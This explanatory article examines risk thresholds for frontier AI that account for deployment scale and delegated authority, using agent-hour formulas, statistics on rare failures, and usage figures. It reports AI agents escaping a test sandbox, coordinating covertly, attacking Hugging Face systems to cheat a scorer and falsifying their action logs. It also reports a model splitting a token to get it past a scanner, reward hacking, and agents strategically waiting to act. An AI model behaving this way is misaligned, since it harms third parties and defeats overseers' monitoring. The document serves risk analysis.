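# Risk thresholds for AI that count how widely it is used and how much authority it holds

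## Capability thresholds and what they assume about deployment

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a developer of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) publishes which severe risks it tracks, what triggers stronger safeguards, and what those safeguards are. In most frameworks the trigger is a capability threshold, a level of model ability that the developer sets in advance and then tests for. The trigger usually does not depend on how the company later uses the model, including how many copies it runs and what powers it gives them. Under proposals for exposure-adjusted thresholds, safeguards would depend on a model's deployment as well as its test results.

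The first frameworks date from late 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI each published one, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a primer on the idea, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to write such frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published as of December 2025, nine of which include capability thresholds.

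### From a test result to a safeguard

A developer starts with a threat model, which describes a plausible way a model could lead to catastrophe, and works out which abilities that would require. An untrained person who wanted to spread a lethal pathogen would need clear instructions for making it, so the ability to give such instructions can serve as a threshold. Evaluators then test each new model and try to draw out its full ability, since a careless test would underestimate it. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer must apply the safeguards its framework specifies for that threshold. These may be tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to run the model), limits on who may use it, or a halt to release.

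OpenAI went through these steps with its model GPT-6 Astra in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's framework if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in one test, Astra found new vulnerabilities and built a chain of browser exploits that broke out of a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running untrusted code) and executed commands on the host machine. Because of the rating, the standard release refuses advanced cyber tasks such as writing proof-of-concept exploits, and at first only a group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity, according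 to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Many frameworks do take deployment into account, but only after a model has crossed a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum explains that developers then judge whether they can safely release the model or train it further with safeguards in place. They may consider the deployment setting when they make this judgement. Meta's framework, for example, distinguished between closed deployment, limited release and open weights. If a model stays below the threshold, its developer doesn't have to make this judgement, however the model's owner uses it.

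### Why capability, and not compute or risk

Regulators and developers have considered setting thresholds for the computing power used to train a model, the model's capability, and the risk it poses. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares the three by how closely each tracks harm and how easy each is to measure.

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run, is the easiest to measure, and a developer can forecast it before the run begins. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. But compute is only loosely related to harm. Better algorithms can produce dangerous abilities with less of it, and some large models have only harmless abilities. A developer can also raise a model's performance after training by letting it compute for longer on each question, and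 *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below the legal threshold as powerful as those above it. Another drawback is that a fixed threshold catches more models every year, at an accelerating rate, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute only as a first filter, to select models for closer examination. Existing compute thresholds also ignore how much a model is used. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares the legal regimes, finds that they all count training computation and that none attaches a duty to the computation used to run a model.

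A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, which is what people care about. Other industries have used such limits for decades. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators call a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Both limits account for operating time. AI developers have no comparable record of failures from which to calculate such a figure, and AI systems may fail in new ways. Koessler and colleagues judge current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable, and add that a strict limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates.

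Capability tracks harm better than compute does, and evaluators can measure it more easily than risk. That is why it became the most common basis for thresholds, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* explains. Koessler and colleagues also recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds when they make decisions. They say companies should first decide how much risk is too much, then use that figure to help set the thresholds.

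Neither group treats capability as the same thing as risk. The Forum's brief concedes that capability thresholds alone may miss how people use a system after deployment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the approach more sharply, saying that it mainly captures the possibility of harm and often neglects the conditions that make harm more or less likely. A threshold that ignores likelihood can be too lax or too strict. Koessler and colleagues point out that it may be too strict because other barriers may already prevent the harm.

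### Misuse and misalignment

The conditions that matter depend on where the danger comes from. In misuse, a person deliberately uses the model to do harm, as when a criminal has it write malicious software. In misalignment, an AI system causes harm by pursuing something its developer or user did not intend. For example, an agent told to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests, even though the person giving the instructions had no bad purpose.

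In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a more serious case, in which models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, the models obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy research institute CSIS, summarises that account and treats the incident as a combination of two risks, misalignment and strong capability. Researchers reserve the term "egregious misalignment" for worse cases, in which an AI strategically deceives its developers and works against them.

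The risk of misuse depends largely on how many malicious people there are, what resources they have and whether they can get hold of the model. A developer can respond by training the model to refuse or by restricting access. A misaligned agent can cause harm without any malicious person being involved. How much harm it can do depends heavily on what its owner has connected it to, and the owner may be the developer itself, using the model months before any customer sees it.

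### The vocabulary of deployment

Five terms are needed to describe such arrangements:

- An AI agent is a model with access to tools that works through a task in several steps and chooses each next step itself. An assistant that looks up train times, fills in the booking form and pays for the ticket is an agent. A chatbot that only lists the trains is not.
- An instance is one running copy of a model working on its own task. Two people who question the same chatbot at the same moment are using two instances. If one of those copies starts another to compare hotels, there are three.
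- Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models for its own work, often before release. An engineer at an AI company who asks an unreleased model to find a bug in the payroll software is deploying it internally.
- Delegated authority consists of the decisions and actions an agent may take without a person approving each one. A household assistant that pays any bill under £50 by itself, and asks about larger ones, has a little.
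- Exposure is how much opportunity a deployed AI has to cause harm, given its volume of use and its authority. A shop's assistant that drafts twenty replies a day for a clerk to check has low exposure. If it answered 20,000 customers a day and issued refunds itself, its exposure would be far higher.

High exposure can arise earliest in internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy statement of November 2026, treats this as a separate stage between research and external deployment. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese news outlet IT之家, OpenAI's staff can give a model wider access at this stage to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, and the company acknowledges that this raises the risk. If such access went badly wrong, people could no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI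 makes inside the company, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). The same paper observes that most existing frameworks trace loss of control to faults in the model, such as deception or a drift in its behaviour.

### One model, two deployments

Suppose a company has built a model and could use it in two ways. In the first, ten engineers each use one copy while writing software, and the model's commands run only after the engineer has read and approved them. In the second, the company runs several thousand agents day and night. They start more copies of themselves for subtasks, nobody reads their commands, and they can launch jobs on the training cluster, the computers the company is using to build its next model.

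Suppose also that the model has a rare fault that makes it respond to a stalled task by searching for passwords no one gave it and trying them. With ten engineers at their desks, somebody has a fair chance of spotting the strange command and refusing it, although a tired reviewer might let it through. The unattended agents would run the command without review, perhaps many times before anyone reads a log. An agent on the training cluster could then reach the code, data or weights of the next model.

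A capability test gives both deployments the same score because they use the same model. If that score is above the threshold, both deployments trigger extra safeguards, including the one in which ten people already check every command; if it is below, neither does. A single score works for both only if developers use models of a given ability in roughly the same way, or at least in the way that the people who set the threshold had in mind. This assumption is easy to overlook because the test result doesn't depend on it.

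The agents in the two deployments might also behave differently. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrusted AI systems under control, suggests in *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* that AIs might consider ambitious strategies only once they are clearly operating in the real world, with access to more computing power and more room to act. Redwood also argues that such aims could spread between agents through the context they share. Tests before release would then miss these aims, because they would not yet exist. This is conjecture, but if it is right, the two deployments differ more than a count of agents suggests.

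### What capability tests do well

Capability thresholds have lasted for good reasons, and any added measure has to do as well or better. A developer can test capabilities before release, when it can still hold the model back, and evaluators need only the model, some tools and a set of tasks. Exposure is harder to know at that point because nobody can yet count the customers who will sign up or list the permissions that staff will grant over the following months. Fixing a threshold beforehand also makes it harder to excuse a risk later, and Koessler and colleagues note that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight. A limit on exposure would need to be just as definite in advance.

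Capability tests also give early warning. Abilities tend to build up from one model to the next, so a developer can often prepare before a model reaches a threshold. In June 2025, as its models approached the "High" threshold for biology, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing and additional security controls. It also gave notice that Astra might reach the Critical cyber level, though it did not yet have the evidence to confirm that rating. The Frontier Model Forum values this "if-then" structure because it helps developers avoid adding safeguards too early or too late.

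Capability triggers still have supporters after the events of 2026. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies agree not to pass a common ceiling on capability until they can monitor their models better. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that one of his suggested measures is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Even this simple figure is hard to turn into a shared rule, because each laboratory measures it on different data and later training can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity recorded earlier. Measures of exposure will have faults too, but they should be compared with existing capability tests, which are also imperfect.

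The argument most relevant to exposure is that capable models tend to be widely used. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives this as one of its main reasons why risk rises with capability. Companies keep weak models away from high-stakes work and have people check their output because the models are not good enough to justify anything more. As models improve, companies gain a strong commercial reason to run them autonomously, at massive scale and with substantial access. A high capability score would then predict high exposure, and measuring exposure separately might add little.

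Redwood's rough estimates show how much this reasoning assumes about deployment. They put the danger from AIs that triple the pace of AI research, with no special precautions, at the equivalent of a 0.25 per cent chance of an AI takeover. The figure rises to about 5 per cent for a tenfold speed-up and 25 per cent for AIs just able to automate the research entirely. These are one researcher's guesses, described in the post as very uncertain, and they rest on a forecast of the access that companies will give AIs at each stage. If companies gave AIs different access, the same level of ability would carry a different risk.

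The link between ability and use is also a tendency across successive models, and is much less useful for predicting how use of a single model will change while it is in service. A company could start with ten engineers who approve every command and, by the end of the quarter, be running thousands of unattended agents on the same weights, with no change in the capability score.

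## How misalignment risk grows with use

When a company goes from running ten supervised copies of a model to running thousands unattended, the same model has more chances to do damage. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, gives three reasons why misalignment risk rises as AI improves. Two concern the model itself, and the third is wider use.

Misalignment risk may grow partly because the model's aims get worse. Greenblatt expects AIs with stronger opaque reasoning, which people can't read, to be more likely to turn against their developers without anyone noticing or training the problem away. He also expects developers to get more of their models' ability from reinforcement learning on long tasks, which rewards a model for its results, and thinks this makes misalignment more likely.

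A misaligned model could also achieve more if it were used more widely. While doing its assigned job, it could quietly weaken the company's computer security or sabotage its safety research. It would have a better chance of escaping the company's control. Taking power from humanity would be a further, much harder step that only a very capable AI could manage.

The company decides how widely a model is used and how much authority it has. Greenblatt forecasts that companies will give better models more autonomy and wider access, which is likely but not inevitable. A company could give wide permissions to a weak model, which might delete a customer database but could not take over anything. Or it could confine a very capable model to a few closely watched tasks.

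Greenblatt expects egregious misalignment to become plausible (above 5 per cent probability) well before the overall danger reaches the equivalent of a 3 per cent chance of AI takeover. He is less confident if models continue to reason in text that people can read. If he is right, there will be a period when a model might be misaligned but does not yet have the combination of abilities and access needed to cause a disaster. A company could use that period to limit the model's access.

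### Counting expected events

A simple formula shows how use enters the calculation:

Expected harmful events = agent-hours × harmful attempts per agent-hour × chance that an attempt is not stopped

An agent-hour is one AI agent running for one hour. An attempt is any harmful action the agent tries to take, by mistake or on purpose. Reviewers, monitoring software and access controls stop some attempts, and the rest become events. Multiplying the number of events by their average severity gives the expected harm.

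Greenblatt's three reasons correspond to different parts of the formula. Worse aims raise the rate of attempts, and greater ability makes an attempt more likely to get past the safeguards. Wider use adds agent-hours, and wider permissions make each event more severe.

Suppose a developer runs 30,000 agents around the clock, for a total of 720,000 agent-hours a day. Each agent makes an average of one harmful attempt per 100,000 hours, and safeguards stop nine in ten attempts. An average of one attempt per million agent-hours then gets through, or 0.72 a day. If these attempts occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance that at least one gets through on a given day is 1 − e^−0.72, or 51 per cent. Over a week, the developer should expect about five to get through, and the chance that none do is below 1 per cent.

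Ten engineers who each use one copy for an eight-hour day produce 80 agent-hours a day. At the same rate of one event per million hours, they would expect one event every 12,500 working days, or about fifty years. The wait would probably be longer, since they read every command before it runs. Counting hours alone, the large fleet has 9,000 times the exposure.

The developer can also use the formula to work out how much its safeguards must improve as the fleet grows. If the number of agents doubles, the developer must halve the share of attempts that get through, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, to keep the number of events level. If the number doubles again, the share must fall to 2.5 per cent. This makes the formula an attractive basis for limits on deployment, but only if someone can estimate the rates.

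Severity is harder to quantify. The 0.72 events a day would matter little if each left a file in the wrong folder, but the company would have to stop work if each altered the code that trains its next model. Much of that difference comes from the permissions the AI has.

### What a clean test can rule out

The rate of one event per million hours was an assumption. A developer would have to estimate the real rate from tests, and tests are small. Suppose the developer's agents run for 10,000 hours in a realistic test and do nothing harmful.

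When a test finds no harmful attempts, statisticians use the "rule of three" to estimate how high the true rate could be. If the true rate is p per hour, the chance of seeing no attempts in n hours is about e^−pn. That chance falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3, so after n hours without an attempt, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3/n. After 10,000 hours, the bound is 3 attempts per 10,000 hours. A fleet that runs 720,000 agent-hours a day could therefore still make up to 216 harmful attempts a day, of which about 22 would get through if safeguards stop nine in ten.

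The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't distinguish a model that would almost never cause trouble from one that would cause it every hour. The same result is much more reassuring for the ten engineers, because even the upper bound allows only one attempt in about forty working days.

To bring the bound down to one per million hours, the developer would need 3 million hours without an event. One agent would take more than 340 years to run for that many hours. The full fleet would take about four days, but the developer would have to deploy it first.

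Chatbots pose the same problem, but their use is measured in prompts instead of hours. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, consider a fault that occurs on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably miss it, but it would occur about a hundred times in a deployment that handles ten billion.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

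A developer can learn more from a small test by measuring how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the fact that a language model's answers to the same request vary. A model might refuse a forbidden request 998 times out of a thousand and comply twice. The request's "elicitation probability", their term for the share of answers that show the unwanted behaviour, is then 0.2 per cent. A single trial would most likely have produced a refusal and looked safe.

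Their method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each request in the test set.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises and spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect roughly a straight line.
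4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n. If the line has slope a (a negative number) and intercept b, the predicted score of the worst request among n is −(log n + b)/a.

With 1,000 test requests, for example, a developer can measure how the score grows from the top 1 per cent to the top 0.1 per cent. It can then project the score of the top 0.001 per cent, which a deployment of 100,000 requests would probably reach.

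Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried this on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each substance so they could check the forecasts against actual results. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their settings for the worst request, 72 per cent did. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other forecasts must have been far off, mostly where the probabilities were very small. The method underestimated the probability 34 per cent of the time, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores underestimated it 72 per cent of the time.

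They also forecast misaligned choices. They gave one model 100,000 different sets of standing instructions, such as those for a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions, such as whether to carry out changes that would temporarily shut it down. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. This is weaker evidence about agents, because a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour in open-ended work. The simulated deployments were also at most a thousand times larger than the tests and drew on the same kinds of request.

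Schwarzer and Niekum found that this last condition matters a great deal. They tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of conversations, measuring how likely each model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They explain that if deployment contains a kind of prompt so rare that the test set has none, the line describes only the common kinds. Drawing the line differently can't fix this if the common prompts reveal little about the rare ones. They propose training the model itself so that its worst scores follow the line. This cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, a game with a secret password and a grid with hidden traps.

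Small probabilities of harm are also difficult to measure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked models 313 harmful questions without any trick to get round their training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of them when asked once. After 10,000 tries at each question, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent. To reduce the number of samples needed, the researchers made an unsafe version of each model that gave harmful answers often, then corrected for how much less likely the original was to give them. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that an innocent rewording of a question could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a test with one wording of each question can mislead. Estimates across a whole test set still predicted the average and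 worst risk on new questions well.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used a more direct method to forecast how often a new model would give bad replies after release. They took real conversations with an older model, replaced the last reply with one from the new model, and used the share of bad replies as the forecast. Over several releases and about 1.3 million conversations, most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the rate they later measured. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was for a form of reward hacking, which is completing a task in an unintended way that earns a higher reward. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, which engineers could reduce.

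This method needs enough conversations for a failure to appear. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that it loses precision as events become rarer. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The main experiments also left out traffic from coding agents and simulated only one reply at a time, so they are a better guide to chatbots than to agents that work for days. The researchers report promising early results for agents when they also simulate the tools.

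### When copies fail together

The 51 per cent figure depends on the agents failing independently. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of a harmful failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one that day is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 per cent, and the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million. The company should therefore plan for frequent small incidents.

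Now suppose that all the copies share a single fault, and that there is a 0.1 per cent chance that something triggers it on any given day. All 1,000 copies would then fail together on about one day in 1,000, and none would fail on the other days. The expected number of failures is one a day in both cases, but the company would need very different safeguards, because a security team that can handle one incident a day may be unable to handle 1,000 in an afternoon.

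Copies of a model have the same weights, and often the same instructions and tools, so an input that causes one to fail is likely to cause others to fail too. A real fleet will fall somewhere between copies failing independently and all failing together, and the company cannot determine where from the mean number of failures.

Cooperation between agents makes the formula even less accurate. If one agent's failure leads others to fail, the rate of attempts is no longer fixed, so the expected number of events rises and the worst case gets worse. Agents working together may also do things that none could do alone, so the average severity of separate incidents would underestimate the harm. Safeguards can fail together too. If one agent finds a gap in the monitoring and tells the others, the chance of stopping each of them falls.

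### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved all of these effects. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks, and each was supposed to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

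The attack grew out of the agents' joint effort to cheat. They already had a way to work out the answers, but they believed an automatic scorer would reject answers obtained improperly. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have passed without the attack.

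An average participation rate would have revealed little. At most a few per cent of all the agents OpenAI launched took part in the attack, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the shared message board during the attack did. That share had been about 20 per cent until one agent showed that a way in worked. Whether an agent joined therefore depended heavily on what other agents had found and told it, which an evaluator testing one agent at a time could not have measured.

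The agents also had a common reason to misbehave. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed came from a set of 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Some agents then stopped working on their own tasks to pursue the group's aims. Wijk and colleagues found agents that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, and one that sent out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The agents coordinated far from perfectly and sometimes got in each other's way.

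None of this gives a rate that a company could apply to its office assistants. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for these tests, and many of the tasks were impossible, which pushed agents towards cheating. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Other copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. Monitoring can have the same problem, because a monitor and agents that are copies of one model may share a fault.

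### Agents that wait

The formula also wrongly treats all agent-hours as equal. OpenAI found that agents using extremely large amounts of reasoning effort were the main drivers of the July incident. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a model built to work for long periods. Earlier models gave up when their sandbox blocked an action, but this one kept trying and found a gap in it after an hour. Ten agents that each run for 100 hours may therefore make more harmful attempts than 1,000 agents that each run for one. A developer can account for this by estimating separate rates for short and long runs.

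An AI that deliberately waits to cause harm is a much harder problem. The blog Cold Takes considers an AI that aims for the wrong state of the world far more dangerous than one that does accidental damage. The first kind might have reason to behave well until it had a good chance of success, since an early attempt could lead its developer to shut it down or retrain it. Its hourly rate of harmful attempts would be close to zero for months and then jump.

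Suppose the fleet of 30,000 agents runs for 100 days, or 72 million agent-hours, without incident. By the rule of three, the rate is below one incident per 24 million agent-hours, so the developer would expect at most 0.03 incidents the next day. But if the agents have been waiting for access to the training cluster, and an engineer grants it that morning, the real chance of an incident that day could be close to 100%. The copies might also all recognise the same opportunity, and would then act together.

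For such an agent, the number of good opportunities matters more than the number of hours of use. How good an opportunity is depends on what the agent is allowed to access, how closely it is watched, and whether it is capable enough to succeed. More hours make it more likely that some agent will come across a good opportunity, but a single agent with the right access could be more dangerous than thousands sorting invoices.

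Tests are also less informative about this kind of agent. A test that is safe for the developer gives the agent no real chance of success, and the model may realise this. Williams and colleagues note that models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. Their replayed conversations largely avoid this problem, because models seem to suspect a test about as rarely in them as in real traffic. But a replayed conversation about someone's homework gives a strategic agent no opportunity to act on.

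Accidents and cheating fit the hourly model better because they usually arise from the task in hand. Some of the July agents, for example, tried to falsify the records of their own actions, but in every case the investigators saw, the stated purpose was to fool the automatic scorer, not a person. This behaviour was more likely with long runs, impossible tasks and contact with other agents, all of which a developer can count. A developer would have much less to count if an agent were waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave.

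### Finding problems through use

Wide use has the advantage of revealing faults sooner. If a fault occurs once per million hours, a test of 10,000 hours has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, while the full fleet has a 51 per cent chance of revealing it on the first day. Because the copies are the same, a developer that finds and fixes a fault in one can fix it in all of them.

OpenAI's long-running model is the best example in support of this argument. OpenAI first gave a limited number of staff monitored access to the model, which revealed failures that its existing tests had missed. In one, the model split a password-like token in two to get it past a scanner. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that examines the model's entire course of work as well as individual actions. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards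 caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

Ordinary use of an older model can also expose faults in the next one. Williams and colleagues found that replaying past conversations would have revealed a new form of reward hacking in GPT-5.1 before its release.

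A failure can serve as a warning only if someone understands it in time. OpenAI's agents left their first unauthorised message on 12 May 2026, and later that month an internal team saw both the messages and the forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the messages were. Staff rebuilt the affected system and evaluations resumed. An alert on 19 July finally led to the investigation that uncovered the attack, but by then the agents had already been inside Hugging Face's systems.

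Use may also grow faster than a developer can learn from it. Before June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. If the agents failed at the same rate per hour and staff hours stayed about the same, failures would have more than tripled over the summer.

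The long-running model is therefore better evidence for widening use gradually than for using a model widely from the start. A limited release exposes common faults while there are few copies and mistakes do little harm, so the developer can fix them before adding more agents. This approach works best for failures that are frequent, visible and mild. A strategic agent could behave well throughout a limited release and wait to misbehave until its good record had earned it wider access.

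## Counting agents and agent-hours

A developer that wants to widen use in stages needs a unit for measuring use. It could count the agents it has registered, the instances running at once, the hours they run, the tokens they process, what those tokens cost, or the actions the agents take. These measures don't always rise and fall together. A faster model does the same work in fewer hours, and a price cut can reduce spending while use grows. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on their internal use of agents, but in different units.

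### Registered agents

The simplest count is the number of entries in a company's list of approved agents. If each entry records the agent's owner and permissions, the list helps staff find who is responsible when an agent misbehaves.

A register of agents is a poor guide to how many are running. One entry for an invoice assistant might cover one instance on a quiet Sunday and 500 at the end of the month. Another entry might stay on the list long after people stop using the agent. Sub-agents, the copies that an agent starts to handle parts of its task, may have no entry at all. A register with one entry per model would have listed only two entries for the agents involved in July's attack on Hugging Face, because they were all copies of two models.

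### Instances running at once

A count of running instances measures the fleet's size at a given moment. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the number at over 30,000. The phrase "at any one time" suggests a typical level, so the peak may have been higher. The total also depends on whether an agent waiting for an engineer's reply counts as running.

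OpenAI reports how many agents each researcher runs at once. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of its researchers were running at least four and over 10 per cent were running at least 16, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The count is each researcher's peak for the day and includes sub-agents, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September. If sub-agents were left out, a researcher whose one agent had split its task among twenty others would be counted as running one. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

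These shares can't be turned into a total for the company, because a researcher with 16 agents and one with 400 both fall into the top group. Adding up everyone's peaks would also overstate the company's peak, because people reach theirs at different times of day.

### Agent-hours

Four agents that each run for two hours use eight agent-hours, which OpenAI calls one agent-workday. Its mid-August figure was 3.1 agent-workdays, which eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts to 24.8 agent-hours for every eight hours of human work. The article cautions that this doesn't mean an AI did three days of a person's research in one day.

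Agent-hours measure how much time agents have had in which to go wrong, which a count of the agents running at one moment misses. But agents do much more in some hours than in others. For example, OpenAI's researchers increasingly have agents watch over training runs. An agent that checks a run every ten minutes uses as many agent-hours as one that rewrites code the whole time.

Changes in speed also distort a count of agent-hours. If a new model works three times as fast, a company can get the same work done in a third of the agent-hours, so a limit on agent-hours would allow three times as much work as intended.

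Averages also hide the heaviest users. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, users at the 99th percentile within the company regularly generated more than 60 hours of work a day from Codex, its coding agent, by running several agents in parallel. Sixty hours a day is equivalent to two and a half agents running without a break.

### OpenAI's two agent-workday figures

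In November, OpenAI published a second set of figures, in which agent use rose from 0.5 agent-workdays per researcher in May to 5.7 in October. The October figure is not directly comparable with August's 3.1, so the 84 per cent difference between them doesn't measure growth in use over those two months. August's figure is per workday of human labour and mostly excludes weekends, while October's is per researcher per calendar day, as the news site Infobae reports, and includes them.

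The comparison depends on how many hours researchers work. If they work five eight-hour days a week, August's 3.1 becomes 3.1 × 5/7, or 2.2 agent-workdays per calendar day, and growth to October was about 2.6-fold. If they work 60 hours a week, which is 7.5 standard workdays, August's figure becomes 3.3 and growth was 1.7-fold. The published figures don't show which assumption is closer.

The May figure, at least, fits OpenAI's earlier report that before June its agents ran for less time than its researchers worked. Assuming a five-day workweek, 0.5 per calendar day is 0.7 per human workday, which is less than one.

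October's figure also shows how much an average can differ from a peak. A researcher who uses 5.7 agent-workdays, or about 46 agent-hours, per day has an average of 1.9 agents running at any moment, including nights and weekends. The mid-October shares imply that individual peaks averaged at least 3.9 agents, even assuming that nobody in the top group ran more than 16 and everyone with fewer than four ran none.

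The main published figures, with what each one counts, are:

| Measure | Value | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent-workdays, mid-August | 3.1 | Per eight-hour workday of human labour, across the research organisation |
| OpenAI agent-workdays, May and October | 0.5 and 5.7 | Per researcher per calendar day |
| OpenAI researchers running 4 or more agents, mid-October | Over two-thirds | Most agents running at once, including sub-agents |
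| OpenAI researchers running 16 or more agents, mid-October | Over 10% | Most agents running at once, including sub-agents |
| OpenAI median daily use, August, September and October | $600, $1,500 and $2,400 | Per researcher, at list prices |
| OpenAI 90th-percentile daily use, August, September and October | $7,000, $11,000 and $23,000 | Per researcher, at list prices |
| Anthropic agents, August | About 30,000 | Running at any one time on its most-used internal platform |
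| Anthropic agent decisions, August | Over 1 billion | Checked by its monitor during the month |

OpenAI's figures cover most of its researchers' use of coding agents. They probably leave out agents that run inside tests, such as those in the July attack.

### Tokens and spending

Tokens are the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads and writes. Developers charge customers by the token, so they already have records of token use. Token counts are a better measure of a model's work than running time, because an agent uses hardly any tokens while it waits for a program to finish.

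A token count depends on which tokens are included. An agent usually rereads its instructions and earlier work at every step. If it rereads 50,000 tokens at each of 100 steps, it takes in 5 million, though it may write only 20,000. A limit set in tokens would have to specify whether it covers tokens read, tokens written, or both. The Free Press Journal reports that the "output" of OpenAI's typical research employee rose 124-fold between December and August, but it gives no unit, so readers can't convert the figure into hours or actions.

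A model that reasons at length before each step will also use more tokens without doing more. The extra tokens may still be worth recording, because heavy reasoning played a part in the July incident.

Spending combines these different kinds of token into one sum. Larger models usually cost more per token, so spending also gives some weight to the model's size. OpenAI values its researchers' use at the prices it charges outside customers, which don't show what the computing costs OpenAI itself. OpenAI's November report, also titled *Research acceleration*, puts the median researcher's use at $2,400 a day in October, up 62 per cent from September, and the 90th percentile at $23,000, up 105 per cent. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the September amounts as $1,500 and $11,000.

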